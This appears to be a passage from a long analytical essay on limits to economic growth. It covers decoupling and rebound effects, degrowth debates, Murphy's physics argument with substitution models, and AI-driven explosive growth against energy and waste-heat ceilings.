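Vogel and Hickel make a convincing case that rich countries are not cutting emissions fast enough, but a less convincing case that growth is the reason. A carbon budget can last indefinitely only if people use less of it every year. The remaining budget for 1.5°C is now 150 billion tonnes, or about three and a half years of emissions at the current level. To stay within it, the world would have to cut emissions by about a quarter every year, starting now, and ending GDP growth would contribute two or three percentage points of that annual cut.

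The British figures lead to the same conclusion. If the economy had not grown but carbon intensity had still fallen by 5.3% a year, emissions would have fallen at the same rate instead of by 3.1% a year. That would have closed about a sixth of the gap to the 16% needed by 2025.

Vogel and Hickel reject this kind of calculation. They propose cutting the most polluting and least necessary activities, such as the use of private jets and sports utility vehicles, rather than shrinking every activity equally. Such targeted cuts would also lower carbon intensity. They cite a scenario in which 30 European countries reduce energy demand by 55% by 2050, about half of it through lower consumption. This is a fair reply, and it makes the composition of output more important than its total. They concede that countries with very high emissions might exceed their fair shares even with such policies.

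### Rebound

More efficient technology usually saves less energy than engineers expect, because it makes energy services cheaper and people use more of them. Suppose a driver covers 10,000 kilometres a year on 800 litres of petrol and buys a car that needs 20% less fuel per kilometre. The expected saving is 160 litres. If cheaper driving leads the owner to drive 5% further, the car uses 672 litres and the actual saving is 128. The rebound is

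1 − actual saving / expected saving = 1 − 128/160 = 20%.

When a more efficient car makes each mile cheaper, its owner may drive more, which is called direct rebound. The driver may also spend the money saved on a flight, which uses fuel too, and cheaper energy services can make the whole economy grow faster. Economy-wide rebound includes all these effects. If it exceeds 100%, better efficiency increases energy use. This is called Jevons' paradox, after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

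In a 2007 review for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell put direct rebound below 30% for household heating, cooling and car travel in rich countries, and perhaps nearer 10% for transport. Estimates for whole economies are much higher. Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues concluded in 2021 that economy-wide rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. That year, Bruns, Moneta and Stern estimated it at around 100% for the United States, which would mean efficiency gains there had saved almost no energy in the long run.

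Estimates of the rebound vary widely because it is hard to observe what would have happened without the efficiency gain. Researchers can measure direct rebound from fuel bills and odometer readings, but to estimate the economy-wide effect they have to model the economy or separate efficiency from everything else that changes energy use. The evidence supports a large rebound, but it does not show that efficiency gains generally increase total energy use.

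The decoupling figures above already include rebound, because they compare actual energy use with actual GDP. But rebound makes engineers' estimates of future savings too optimistic, unless a tax or a cap on energy use keeps people from using more of the cheaper service. A study cited by Haberl and colleagues suggests that lower consumption also causes rebound. For example, someone who gives up driving may spend the petrol money on other things that use energy.

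### Why carbon can reach zero and energy and materials cannot

Carbon dioxide emissions from energy are the product of three quantities:

emissions = GDP × (energy / GDP) × (emissions / energy).

The carbon dioxide emitted per unit of energy can fall to zero, because solar panels and nuclear reactors can supply the same electricity as coal without emitting carbon dioxide as they run. If it reached zero, energy emissions would be zero at any level of GDP. Energy and material use per unit of GDP can fall a long way, but not to zero, because every process that moves, heats or transforms something needs energy, and people will always need food, water and shelter, which are made of matter.

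Rebound also does less harm once energy is clean. If cheap solar power leads people to use twice as much of it, emissions barely change, although the extra panels require land and metal.

The world is still far from this point. In 2025, emissions per unit of energy fell by only 0.9%, half as much as energy use per unit of GDP did. At that rate, they would take nearly 80 years to halve. Electricity is changing faster. According to the IEA, the increase in renewable and nuclear generation in 2025 exceeded the increase in total generation, so fossil generation fell slightly. But electricity demand is also rising quickly. It grew by 3% in 2025, and the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* (2026) forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027.

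Some emissions, such as the carbon dioxide that limestone releases when people make cement, will be difficult to eliminate even with clean power. Reaching net zero would then require removing an equal amount from the air. New forests already absorb a good deal, but the Global Carbon Project estimates that all other removal methods together offset less than 30 minutes of the world's fossil emissions each year.

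Material use is likely to remain a problem even after carbon emissions are solved, because clean energy equipment needs materials too. Only 6.9% of the materials people use come from recycled sources, according to Circular Online's *Only 6.9% of materials used globally come from recycled sources*, and the share has fallen since 2015.

Even if people deliberately consumed less, the economy would still use considerable energy and materials. *The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (2024) calculates what the United Kingdom would use if everyone consumed enough for a good life and no more. The energy footprint would fall by 35%, from 255 to 165 gigajoules per person, but the material footprint would fall by only 18%. A more basic "decent living" scenario would need far less material, at 5.7 tonnes per person a year.

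### Green growth, degrowth and indifference to GDP

Supporters of green growth want governments to cut environmental damage through clean technology, efficiency and pricing while the economy keeps growing. Institutions such as the OECD and the World Bank promote the idea, though their definitions range from absolute to only relative decoupling. The best evidence for green growth is on carbon dioxide, because emissions can in principle reach zero at any level of output and some countries have already cut them while growing. According to the IEA, clean technologies installed since 2019 avoided about 3 billion tonnes of emissions in 2025, or 8% of the energy-related total. The evidence is weaker for materials, since nobody has shown a sustained global decline in their use alongside economic growth.

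Advocates of degrowth propose that rich countries reduce their use of energy and materials in a planned and fair way, which would leave room for poorer countries to grow. Many accept that this would probably lower GDP, though that is not their aim. Vogel and Hickel want governments to scale down the most damaging industries, limit the purchasing power of the rich, shorten working hours, and guarantee jobs and public services so that people's livelihoods do not depend on growth.

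Some degrowth arguments go beyond the evidence. The countries with falling carbon footprints are evidence of decoupling, even if their footprints are not falling fast enough, yet *Implications of zero-growth economics analysed with an agent-based model* (2025) cites reviews that found no real-world evidence for it. The paper also argues that growth must end because the supply of energy and materials is finite, but this argument concerns how much energy and material the economy uses, not the value of what it produces.

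The economist Jeroen van den Bergh recommends a third position, which he calls "agrowth". Governments would set strict environmental policies and be indifferent to whether GDP rises or falls. Under a firm cap on emissions, for instance, output would grow if carbon intensity fell faster than the cap and shrink if it did not, and the government would not need to know in advance which would happen. Many economists who favour green growth also support caps or carbon taxes, so in practice the disagreement is about what to do if such a policy proves costly. Haberl and colleagues note that states rely on growth for tax revenue, jobs and political support, which may make indifference difficult.

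Most research on decoupling takes a green-growth perspective. In a random sample of 125 of the 835 studies, Haberl and colleagues classed 64% as green growth and only 3% as degrowth, in which they included agrowth. The rest mostly examined whether energy use causes growth or the other way round. Many of the studies recommended efficiency and new technology even when their own data showed no absolute decoupling.

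In *Post-growth: the science of wellbeing within planetary boundaries* (*The Lancet Planetary Health*, 2025), Kallis, Hickel and colleagues reviewed post-growth research, a broad label for work on replacing the goal of GDP growth with human wellbeing within environmental limits. They describe progress in modelling economies that do not grow, finding out why welfare systems depend on growth, and identifying policies that could improve wellbeing with fewer resources. They say major questions remain open, including the politics of such a transition and relations between rich and poor countries.

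In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 studies and judged almost 90% of them to be opinion rather than analysis. Only 17 used a formal model, and 54 analysed quantitative or qualitative data, often from small or unrepresentative samples. Few considered the economy as a whole. Of the few that looked at public support, most concluded that degrowth was politically infeasible.

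Defenders of the field reply that conceptual work is more than opinion, and that searching titles for "degrowth" or "post-growth" misses research under other names, such as ecological macroeconomics. They are right about the search, since Lauer and colleagues' *A comparative review of de- and post-growth modeling studies* (2025) found 75 modelling studies, more than four times as many as the title search. Van den Bergh is also not a neutral judge, because he advocates agrowth, which competes with degrowth. But having more models does not answer the criticism about data. No rich country has deliberately reduced its throughput as much as degrowth advocates propose, so modellers have to assume how workers, investors and voters would respond.

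## Whether value can keep growing on a fixed physical base

Murphy argues that if people stopped increasing their use of energy and materials, whether because of waste heat, a shortage of land or choice, GDP would soon have to stop growing too. Several economists have replied that he misunderstands prices, although some of them also doubt that growth can last forever.

### Murphy's argument

The argument has five steps:

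1. Once energy and material use stop rising, growth has to come from greater efficiency or from activities that need few resources, such as counselling, gambling and trade in fine art.
2. Efficiency gains run out, because physics limits how much people can get from a unit of energy.
3. Nearly all further growth must then come from non-physical activities, so the physical share of spending shrinks towards zero.
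4. Food, energy and materials are essential and in limited supply, so they cannot become almost free.
5. The physical share therefore stops falling at some point, and the rest of the economy stops growing too.

Lighting is Murphy's main example of efficiency gains running out. The light produced per unit of energy has risen roughly tenfold per century, from candles to gas lamps to electric bulbs. LEDs are ten times as efficient as incandescent bulbs, and the theoretical maximum is three times the efficiency of LEDs. At the historical pace, lamps would reach that maximum in about 50 years. But the limit applies to light per watt, and people can still get more use from the same light, for instance by switching lamps off in empty rooms.

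Murphy imagines an economy in which physical goods make up half of output when physical growth stops. If the economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year, their share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. He finds this absurd, because one person could then afford to buy all the food and energy and raise the price. In a scenario he considers more realistic, non-physical activities never exceed 75% of the economy. Total output can then grow from twice its physical part to at most four times, so it can double only once.

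Murphy had made the same case in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, a dinner conversation he reconstructed for his blog, Do the Math. The economist in it agrees that energy's share of GDP, about 10% at the time, might never fall below 1%. Murphy concludes that the other 99% of the economy could not keep growing once energy reached that floor. Energy prices would rise in proportion to any further growth, and the result would be "monetary inflation, but no real growth".

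### Why a minimum share for energy would not stop growth

This conclusion is wrong because a rise in one price is not a rise in all prices. Suppose energy accounts for $1 of spending in a $100 economy, and that share cannot fall. The output of everything else grows by 10% at unchanged prices, from $99 to $108.90. The price of the fixed energy supply also rises by 10%, to $1.10, so energy remains 1% of spending. At the old prices, total output is worth $109.90, so real GDP has grown by 9.9%, while the general price level has risen by only 0.1%.

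The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a formula in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, published on Overcoming Bias. If wellbeing is *U* = *E*^*a* *N*^(1−*a*), where *E* is energy and *N* is everything else, people always spend the share *a* of their income on energy, but *U* can grow without limit as *N* grows, even if *E* stays fixed. Growth would end only if the fixed good took an ever larger share of spending, which is a much stronger condition than its share staying above some minimum.

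Another economist, Noah Smith, attacked the claim about essentials on his blog, Noahpinion. Air is essential and fixed in supply, he wrote, yet it costs nothing. Anyone who tried to buy all of it would drive up the price until they had to stop, and would probably lose money reselling it. This is a good answer to the idea that one buyer could corner the energy market. But air is free because there is far more of it than people can breathe. If a cap on energy forced people to use less than they wanted, energy would have a price, and the example of air does not show how high.

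### Virtual goods and quality

The economist at Murphy's dinner suggested that people could live in virtual mansions and spend weekends in a virtual Paris. Murphy replied that this might require a supercomputer for each person, and that the one at his university used 5 megawatts, about 50,000 times the power of a human body. Running one for each of 8 billion people would take 40,000 terawatts, about 2,000 times present energy use, so the idea depends on much more efficient computers.

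Do the Math also objects that some people would refuse a virtual life, which would keep energy use per person from falling towards zero. But growth on a fixed energy supply does not require energy use to fall. Noah Smith points out that output would still grow if a hundred people refused and everyone else kept getting richer. Hanson adds that average wellbeing would grow exponentially even if only a fixed fraction of people benefited.

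Less exotic goods can also provide more value from the same resources. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets one performance entertain far more people. At the dinner, the economist imagined chefs making ever more beautiful desserts from the same ingredients. Murphy doubted that everyone would value the decoration, but he later conceded that life could keep improving on a fixed energy supply, perhaps for thousands of years. He called this "development" rather than growth, and doubted that it could continue at 2% a year.

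Noah Smith says this concedes the whole argument, because economists count such improvements as growth. He is right about the definition, since real GDP is supposed to include better quality as well as greater quantity. But accepting that quality can improve doesn't settle how fast it can improve, so Murphy's doubt about 2% a year still needs an answer. Physics of Finance (2012), a blog that shares Murphy's view that growth must end fairly soon, calls parts of Smith's criticism fair and accepts that the dialogue may have omitted the economists' best arguments.

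### A model with two goods

A simple model shows what the disagreement depends on. Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, use one to study environmental quality in a growing economy. Let *E* be the supply of physical goods, which stays constant, and *C* the supply of everything else, which grows. The total value that people get from them is

*V* = [(1 − *b*)*C*^*ρ* + *bE*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

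This is the same function that economists use for substitution between inputs, but here the elasticity *σ* describes what people want, not what firms can do. If *σ* is high, people readily accept more of *C* in place of *E*. The physical share of spending is

*bE*^*ρ* / [(1 − *b*)*C*^*ρ* + *bE*^*ρ*].

Suppose, as Murphy does, that physical goods take half of all spending at first (*b* = 0.5) and that *C* grows by 2.3% a year. The table gives total value as a multiple of its starting level, with the physical share of spending in brackets.

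| Years | Non-physical goods | Value if *σ* = 2 | Value if *σ* = 1 | Value if *σ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |
| 100 | 10 | 4.3 (24%) | 3.2 (50%) | 1.82 (91%) |
| 200 | 100 | 30 (9%) | 10 (50%) | 1.98 (99%) |
| 300 | 1,000 | 266 (3%) | 32 (50%) | 1.998 (99.9%) |
| Eventually | No limit | No limit (0%) | No limit (50%) | 2 (100%) |

With an elasticity of 2, value grows without limit and physical goods become a trivial part of spending. But their price relative to other goods rises as *C*^(1/*σ*), so it roughly triples over 100 years. Their share of income falls only because income rises faster than their price. With an elasticity of one, which is Hanson's case, growth continues and the shares stay constant.

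With an elasticity of 0.5, people have a thousand times as much entertainment and advice after 300 years, but they care almost entirely about food, energy and materials, whose supply is fixed. Hoel and Sterner describe a similar economy, in which everything grows except food and water, and those two soon account for nearly all of its value. This result supports Murphy's conclusion but not his description of how growth would end. His economy stalls with the physical share at 25%, or energy's share at 1%, while growth in the model stops only as the physical share approaches 100%.

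When the elasticity *σ* is below one, value can rise to at most *b*^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)) times its starting level, where *b* is the fixed good's initial share of output. That multiple is 2 in the table, but it would be 16 with an elasticity of 0.8 and 512 with 0.9. A smaller initial share also raises the limit. If the fixed good were power alone, which Abbot and Malani put at about 2% of output, value could rise 50-fold with an elasticity of 0.5.

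The model assumes that non-physical goods can multiply without using any more energy. If every concert or consultation needs some minimum amount of energy, their number has a limit whatever the elasticity. Once that limit is reached, *C* can grow only if their quality improves.

### Measured GDP and Baumol's cost disease

Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in output of all goods, weighted by their shares of spending. Since the output of physical goods does not grow in the model, GDP growth equals 2.3% times the non-physical share of spending. Growth starts at 1.15% a year in all three cases. After 100 years it is 1.7% with an elasticity of 2, still 1.15% with an elasticity of 1, and 0.2% with an elasticity of 0.5.

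These figures assume that statisticians keep updating the shares. If they valued everything at first-year prices, GDP would be about 50 times its starting level after 200 years, whatever the elasticity. At the prices of year 200, with an elasticity of 0.5, it would have grown by only 1% in total. Many statistical offices update the prices every year and link the yearly growth rates, a method called chaining. Chained GDP would closely follow the values in the table, so the limit would be visible in it but not in GDP at fixed early prices.

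The low-elasticity case resembles Baumol's cost disease, which the American economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, while factories produce far more per worker. Musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying such services, a growing share of spending goes to them, and their slow productivity gains hold back the growth of the whole economy.

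A society with Baumol's problem can still have more music by moving workers from factories to concert halls. A fixed physical supply is a stricter constraint, because moving workers cannot produce more of the scarce good. The two problems can also occur together. Counselling and professional services, which Murphy lists as activities that need few resources, depend heavily on people's time. If their productivity improves slowly, growth on a fixed physical base could be slow even if people would gladly accept services in place of goods.

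### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between physical goods as a whole and everything else over the range that matters, which would require data from an economy where services grew many times over while physical supply stayed constant. The closest large body of evidence concerns ecosystem services, such as clean water, wildlife and forests. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, collected 735 pairs of income and willingness to pay from 396 studies that asked people what they would pay for such services.

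They found that willingness to pay is about 0.6% higher when income is 1% higher, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. In the two-good model, the elasticity of substitution is the inverse of 0.6, or about 1.7. At face value, this puts ecosystem services in the case in which value can grow without limit.

The results for individual services give reason for caution. Drupp and colleagues found a figure of about 0.4 for water purification and waste treatment, and about 0.9 for spiritual and religious values. Taking the inverses gives elasticities of substitution of 2.5 and 1.1, which would mean that people can replace clean water more easily than a sacred place. More likely, clean water is a necessity, so even poor people pay a large part of their income for it. This looks like easy substitution in the model, which assumes that rich and poor people divide their spending in the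 same way when they face the same prices. The surveys also cover people at today's incomes, so they provide little evidence about a world with a hundred times as many other goods.

The fixed good becomes more expensive at every elasticity in the model, so rising prices do not show whether the elasticity is below one. This applies to the estimate by Drupp and colleagues that the value of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7% a year relative to market goods, and to Hoel and Sterner's observation that British house prices rose fastest in Greater London, where land is scarcest. An elasticity below one would show up as a rising share of spending on the fixed good.

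Most physical goods have not taken up a rising share of the economy over the long run. Power accounts for only 2% of output, and land's share of income has fallen far below its historical level. However, food and energy supplies were growing over that time, so these low shares do not show what would happen if supply were fixed. When energy suddenly became scarce in the 1970s, firms could replace very little of it at first, though they later found ways to use less.

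Abbot and Malani suggest that the weights can change. They assume a long-run elasticity of one between inputs and infer from the quantities used that land's weight in production fell by 1.8% a year relative to that of power, while aluminium's rose by 2.3%. If the weight of a fixed good keeps falling, growth speeds up. But the inferred weights depend on the assumed elasticity, so they cannot confirm it.

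### Growth over thousands of years

Although Hanson rejects Murphy's reasoning about prices, he agrees that growth must end. He wrote that familiar growth rates could not continue for another 10,000 years, because people would run out of better ways to arrange atoms and the speed of light would limit how many new atoms they could reach. The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2009) that economics is about value, not matter, so growth could continue in simulated worlds.

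Hanson replied in *Limits To Growth*, on Overcoming Bias, that a world economy that doubles every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in 10,000 years. There are only about 10⁷⁰ atoms within a million light years of the Earth, so each atom would have to support 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person who lived 10¹⁴⁰ times as well.

To show how extreme such a standard of living would be, Hanson described a gamble for someone at subsistence level whose wellbeing rises with the square root of income. This person can have today's average income, 20 times subsistence, for certain, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and get 10¹⁴⁰ times subsistence if every die shows a one. The square-root assumption implies that they should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no experience could be good enough to justify that choice, and concludes that humans cannot have such a standard of living.

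The example depends heavily on the assumption that wellbeing rises with the square root of income. If it rises with the logarithm instead, the person should gamble only if the chance of winning is better than about 1 in 108. If the gains from extra income diminish faster still, as in an example from Hoel and Sterner, the chance would have to be at least 78%, however large the prize. An enormous income is then not absurd, but it adds little wellbeing beyond what a comfortable one provides. Hanson's argument therefore supports a limit on wellbeing more strongly than a limit on GDP.

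In a second Econlib (2009) post, Caplan imagined a universe with one inhabitant and a virtual reality machine that grants every wish. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours, if they consider virtual reality a good substitute for the real thing. Hanson responded by asking whether such a person, starting from an ordinary life, would stake half their income on an arbitrarily small chance of life with the machine.

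Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made the calculation better known in *This Can't Go On*, which assumes growth of only 2% a year. At that rate, the economy would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so there would have to be several economies the size of today's for every atom.

One objection is that value depends on how people arrange atoms, not on how many they have. There are plenty of possible arrangements, since a memory of just 1,000 bits has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. The limit depends on how much more people could value the best arrangement than an ordinary one. Karnofsky considers this in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as a year of world output, and every atom in the galaxy were a person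 who enjoyed a whole year of such seconds. At 2% annual growth, the economy would produce that much value in about 9,150 years. (He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this shortens the period by only about 116 years.) For growth to continue at that rate for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become 20 billion times better.

Karnofsky says this does not prove that such growth is impossible. He counts only what he calls "really real growth", in which everything valuable about output rises by 2% a year. GDP might rise without meeting that standard, as the gamble with stronger curvature shows. But he is right that a trend only a few centuries old is a poor reason to expect growth to continue for another 10,000 years.

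In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) consider a generous scenario in which people instantly turn the whole mass of the Milky Way into human beings, each of whom produces 10¹⁰⁰ dollars' worth of value a year for 100,000 years. Compared with the present value of all human production today, this is a return of 0.3% a year over that period. Growth of 2% a year would multiply output by 10⁸⁶⁰ over the same period. The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ dollars is arbitrary, but exponential growth would eventually exceed any fixed amount of value per person.

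Noah Smith instead expects growth to end because people will eventually be satisfied. He thinks they may use technology to change their desires, since it would be easier to like the world as it is than to keep producing more. But none of these arguments rules out growth over the next few centuries. At 2% a year, output would be about 2,800 times its present level after 400 years, far short of one world economy per atom.

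## Rapid growth from automation and expansion into space

Limits that are centuries or millennia away at 2% growth would be much closer if growth sped up, as it has over the very long run. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while humanity's earliest doublings probably took thousands of years. Some researchers expect growth to accelerate again once artificial intelligence (AI) can do most human work.

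### Hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth of *y* = *sy*^*B*,

where *y* is output and *s* and *B* are positive constants. (On Nielsen's logistic curve, growth slows as output rises.) The solution is

*y* = [*sB*(*t*ᶜ − *t*)]^(−1/*B*),

which becomes infinite at the date *t*ᶜ. If the economy is now growing at the rate *g*, that date is 1/(*Bg*) years away.

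If *B* is 0.55, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 13.7 and the third 9.3, and an infinite number of doublings fit into 63 years.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this equation to 2,000 years of population data and calculated that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to less than 1% a year.

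Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE. He estimated *B* at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), and the model's median date for infinite output was 2047. He does not expect output to become infinite, and takes the prediction as a sign that the model omits something that will eventually matter.

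The date is also too early by the model's own logic. Without the shocks, an economy that reaches infinity in 2047 would have been growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or 6.5%, a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Starting from the IMF's growth figure of 3.4% for 2025 moves the date to about 2078. Roodman acknowledges that growth since 1960 has fallen short of the model's predictions. When he fits the model to population instead of output, the median date is 2175.

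The acceleration has an economic explanation. Everyone can use an idea at once, unlike a tool, which only a few people can share. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a plain-language account of the same work, gives an example in which labour, capital, skills, technology and output all start at 1. Over a generation, people double the first four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. People then have four times as much to invest, so they add 4 to each input instead of 1, tripling each from 2 to 6. Output rises ninefold, to 36.

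Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman finds that if people can invest in every input, steady growth is almost impossible, and the economy tends either to explode or to decay.

### What a depletable resource does to the explosion

A fixed supply of natural resources does not prevent the explosion in Roodman's model. He gives resources an exponent of 0.1 in a Cobb-Douglas function, and the growth of technology easily makes up for their scarcity. He then tries a resource that renews itself slowly while economic activity depletes it:

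d*R*/d*t* = 0.001*R* − 0.01*Y*.

The resource *R* grows by 0.1% a year if left alone, and shrinks whenever output *Y* exceeds a tenth of the stock. Dasgupta's impact inequality has the same form. While the economy is small, the growing resource speeds up its growth, so the explosion comes about 1,000 years earlier. But as output accelerates, it uses up the resource, and output falls to zero.

The collapse is this severe because the simulation assumes that the economy can produce nothing without the resource and that nobody changes their behaviour as it runs out. Overshoot in World3 depends on long delays, whereas people in Roodman's simulation never respond. He hopes this makes the scenario unrealistic. The simulation still shows that a model of accelerating growth need not lead to infinite output, and that the feedback that accelerates growth can also cause a collapse.

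### The case for growth of 30% a year

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. AI that could replace workers would restore it, because firms could turn extra output directly into more AI workers.

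Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They require output to be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, which rules out recoveries from a disaster. In their simplest model, output is

*Y* = *AK*^*β*,

where *K* includes all machines and AI systems, and *A* is productivity, which grows through research. Although new ideas become harder to find, growth accelerates if *β* is more than about 0.68.

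Land and energy enter this model through *β*, which would be 1 if people could expand every input and is lower when some inputs are fixed. Nordhaus gave land and resources exponents of 0.1 each, which would make *β* 0.8, so growth would still accelerate. But this result holds only if the elasticity of substitution is one. If it is below one, a fixed energy supply eventually caps output, no matter how many AI systems there are. Erdil and Besiroglu count land and energy among the main uncertainties, but complain that people who cite physical limits rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow.

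They also calculate how much investment 30% growth would require with no new ideas. If the computing hardware and electricity to replace one worker cost $15,000, investing about 20% of output would be enough. A higher estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain raises the cost to $150,000, and the economy would then have to invest all its output.

### How fast machines could reproduce themselves

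In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) estimates how fast physical production could grow if robots and computer chips replaced workers. He uses US government tables that record what 402 industries buy from one another and what equipment they hold. He calculates that, with 2017 production methods, physical output would double roughly every year if the whole system reinvested everything it made.

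Growth would be slower if people consumed more of the economy's output instead of reinvesting it. If they reinvested half, the economy would double every 20 months. Reaching this pace would take several years, because today's economy makes few robots and too many consumer goods.

Minerals would hardly slow such an economy, since mining is only about 1% of output. Binder's *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* estimates that poorer ores would make copper and nickel mines need two to three times as much equipment over the first several doublings. This would lower the maximum growth rate only from about 0.79 to 0.77 a year. Oil is a tighter limit, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's reserves. Switching to solar and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

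Energy then limits the speed of growth, because a power system cannot double until it has produced enough energy to build a copy of itself. By Binder's figures, a solar-powered grid takes about 1.6 years to produce that much with current technology. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* proposes thin plastic panels that last only one year and need far less material. The panels, storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines would together generate the energy needed to build them in about ten days, and the system could double in little more than two weeks. This is a theoretical bound that considers only energy. The design depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and on a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours.

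### Energy, land and heat as ceilings

Binder measures physical output instead of GDP because prices would change radically. The growth he forecasts would therefore reach ecological limits much sooner than equally fast growth in the value of services. If production methods don't change, energy use doubles whenever output does.

Solar panels on all the world's land could supply about 6,000 terawatts, according to the same series. Energy use would reach that level after just over eight doublings from today's 19 terawatts. That would take eight years if output doubled every year, or 17 if it doubled every two years. One more doubling would bring energy use to about 12,000 terawatts, which would warm the planet by 7°C if it all came from fusion or fission.

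At around 100 terawatts, solar panels would need more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain, though seawater could supply iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Covering all land with them would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, slightly more than the 5 billion tonnes of known and expected resources. It would also leave no room for farms or forests, so 6,000 terawatts is a physical ceiling far above any sustainable maximum.

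Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) set an even higher ceiling in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note for the research organisation Forethought. They estimate that solar power on Earth could provide 57,000 terawatts, which is about 3,000 times the energy people now use and a third of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, oceans included. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, even perfect black panels would then add about 17,000 terawatts of heat, well past the 7°C threshold. Davidson and colleagues deliberately set aside human constraints, and their figure is useful only as an outer bound.

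Most economists expect much slower growth. Binder mentions a prominent estimate that AI will add about 1% to US GDP over a decade, but objects that it essentially assumes AI will not improve beyond its 2023 abilities. He accepts that growth could stay slow if full automation never happens. His calculation assumes full automation, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely an industrial explosion is.

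Readers of *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1* raised two further objections. One reader argued that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they could hold back everything else. Binder replied that these factories make up a small share of the equipment needed, but said he had not studied them in detail. Another reader asked who would buy all the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is only three or four doublings. The economy would have to double another four or five times to reach the land ceiling. Ordinary consumption might not drive that growth, although an arms race could.

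### Nachtrieb and Smith's timetable

Nachtrieb and Smith extend the calculation beyond the Earth. If energy use starts at *D*₀ and grows at a constant rate *r*, it reaches a ceiling *C* after

*t* = *k*/*r*, where *k* = ln(*C*/*D*₀).

The starting value is 633 exajoules a year. For a stock of fuel, *k* comes from the formula for exponential expiration time and depends slightly on *r*. The speed-of-light limit also depends on *r*.

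| Limit | *k* | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 9.1 | 910 | 303 | 61 |
| Waste heat brings the surface to 100°C | 10.0 | 1,000 | 333 | 67 |
| Ocean deuterium runs out | 19–22 | 1,930 | 680 | 147 |
| The Sun's entire output | 30.6 | 3,060 | 1,020 | 204 |
| Expansion reaches the speed of light | 36–44 | 4,360 | 1,340 | 237 |

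The striking figure is 67 years to boiling, but it combines two quantities that do not belong together. The 633 exajoules cover all the energy that people use, while the 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity use by data centres. In 2024 data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity, or some 1.5 exajoules. At 15% growth, they would need

ln(633/1.5)/0.15 = 40 years

just to use as much energy as the whole world does today. Boiling is therefore about 107 years away, not 67. Nachtrieb and Smith do treat AI and other demand separately in their computer simulation, where solar panels cover the Earth by about 2100.

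The heat balance also leaves out the greenhouse effect, which reduces the added heat needed to boil the surface. Including it lowers *k* to about 9.5 and makes the date three or four years earlier.

*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post responding to the paper, points out that 67 years is an upper bound for human survival, because the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface boiled. This is correct and matters more than the greenhouse error. Data centres growing by 15% a year from their actual size would bring waste heat to the 7°C threshold in about 83 years. But the post also assumes the starting figure covers only data centres, and so misses the 40-year correction.

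None of these dates is a forecast. Growth of 15% for 83 years would multiply data centres' electricity use about 250,000 times. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow this growth much earlier, including higher electricity prices, more efficient chips and a shortage of new text to train AI models on.

### Why a higher ceiling buys little time

If output is proportional to energy use, raising the limit on energy use tenfold allows an economy ten times as large. The time that exponential growth takes to reach the limit increases only with the logarithm of the limit, just as the time it takes to use up a stock of fuel increases only with the logarithm of the stock.

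| Increase in the ceiling and in final output | Delay at 2% growth | Delay at 15% growth | Delay if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 35 years | 5 years | 1 year |
| 10 times | 115 years | 15 years | 3 years |
| 1,000 times | 345 years | 46 years | 10 years |
| 2.2 billion times (from sunlight reaching the Earth to the Sun's whole output) | 1,075 years | 143 years | 31 years |

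The exact maximum size of the economy therefore matters a great deal for how rich people could eventually become, but much less for when growth must slow.

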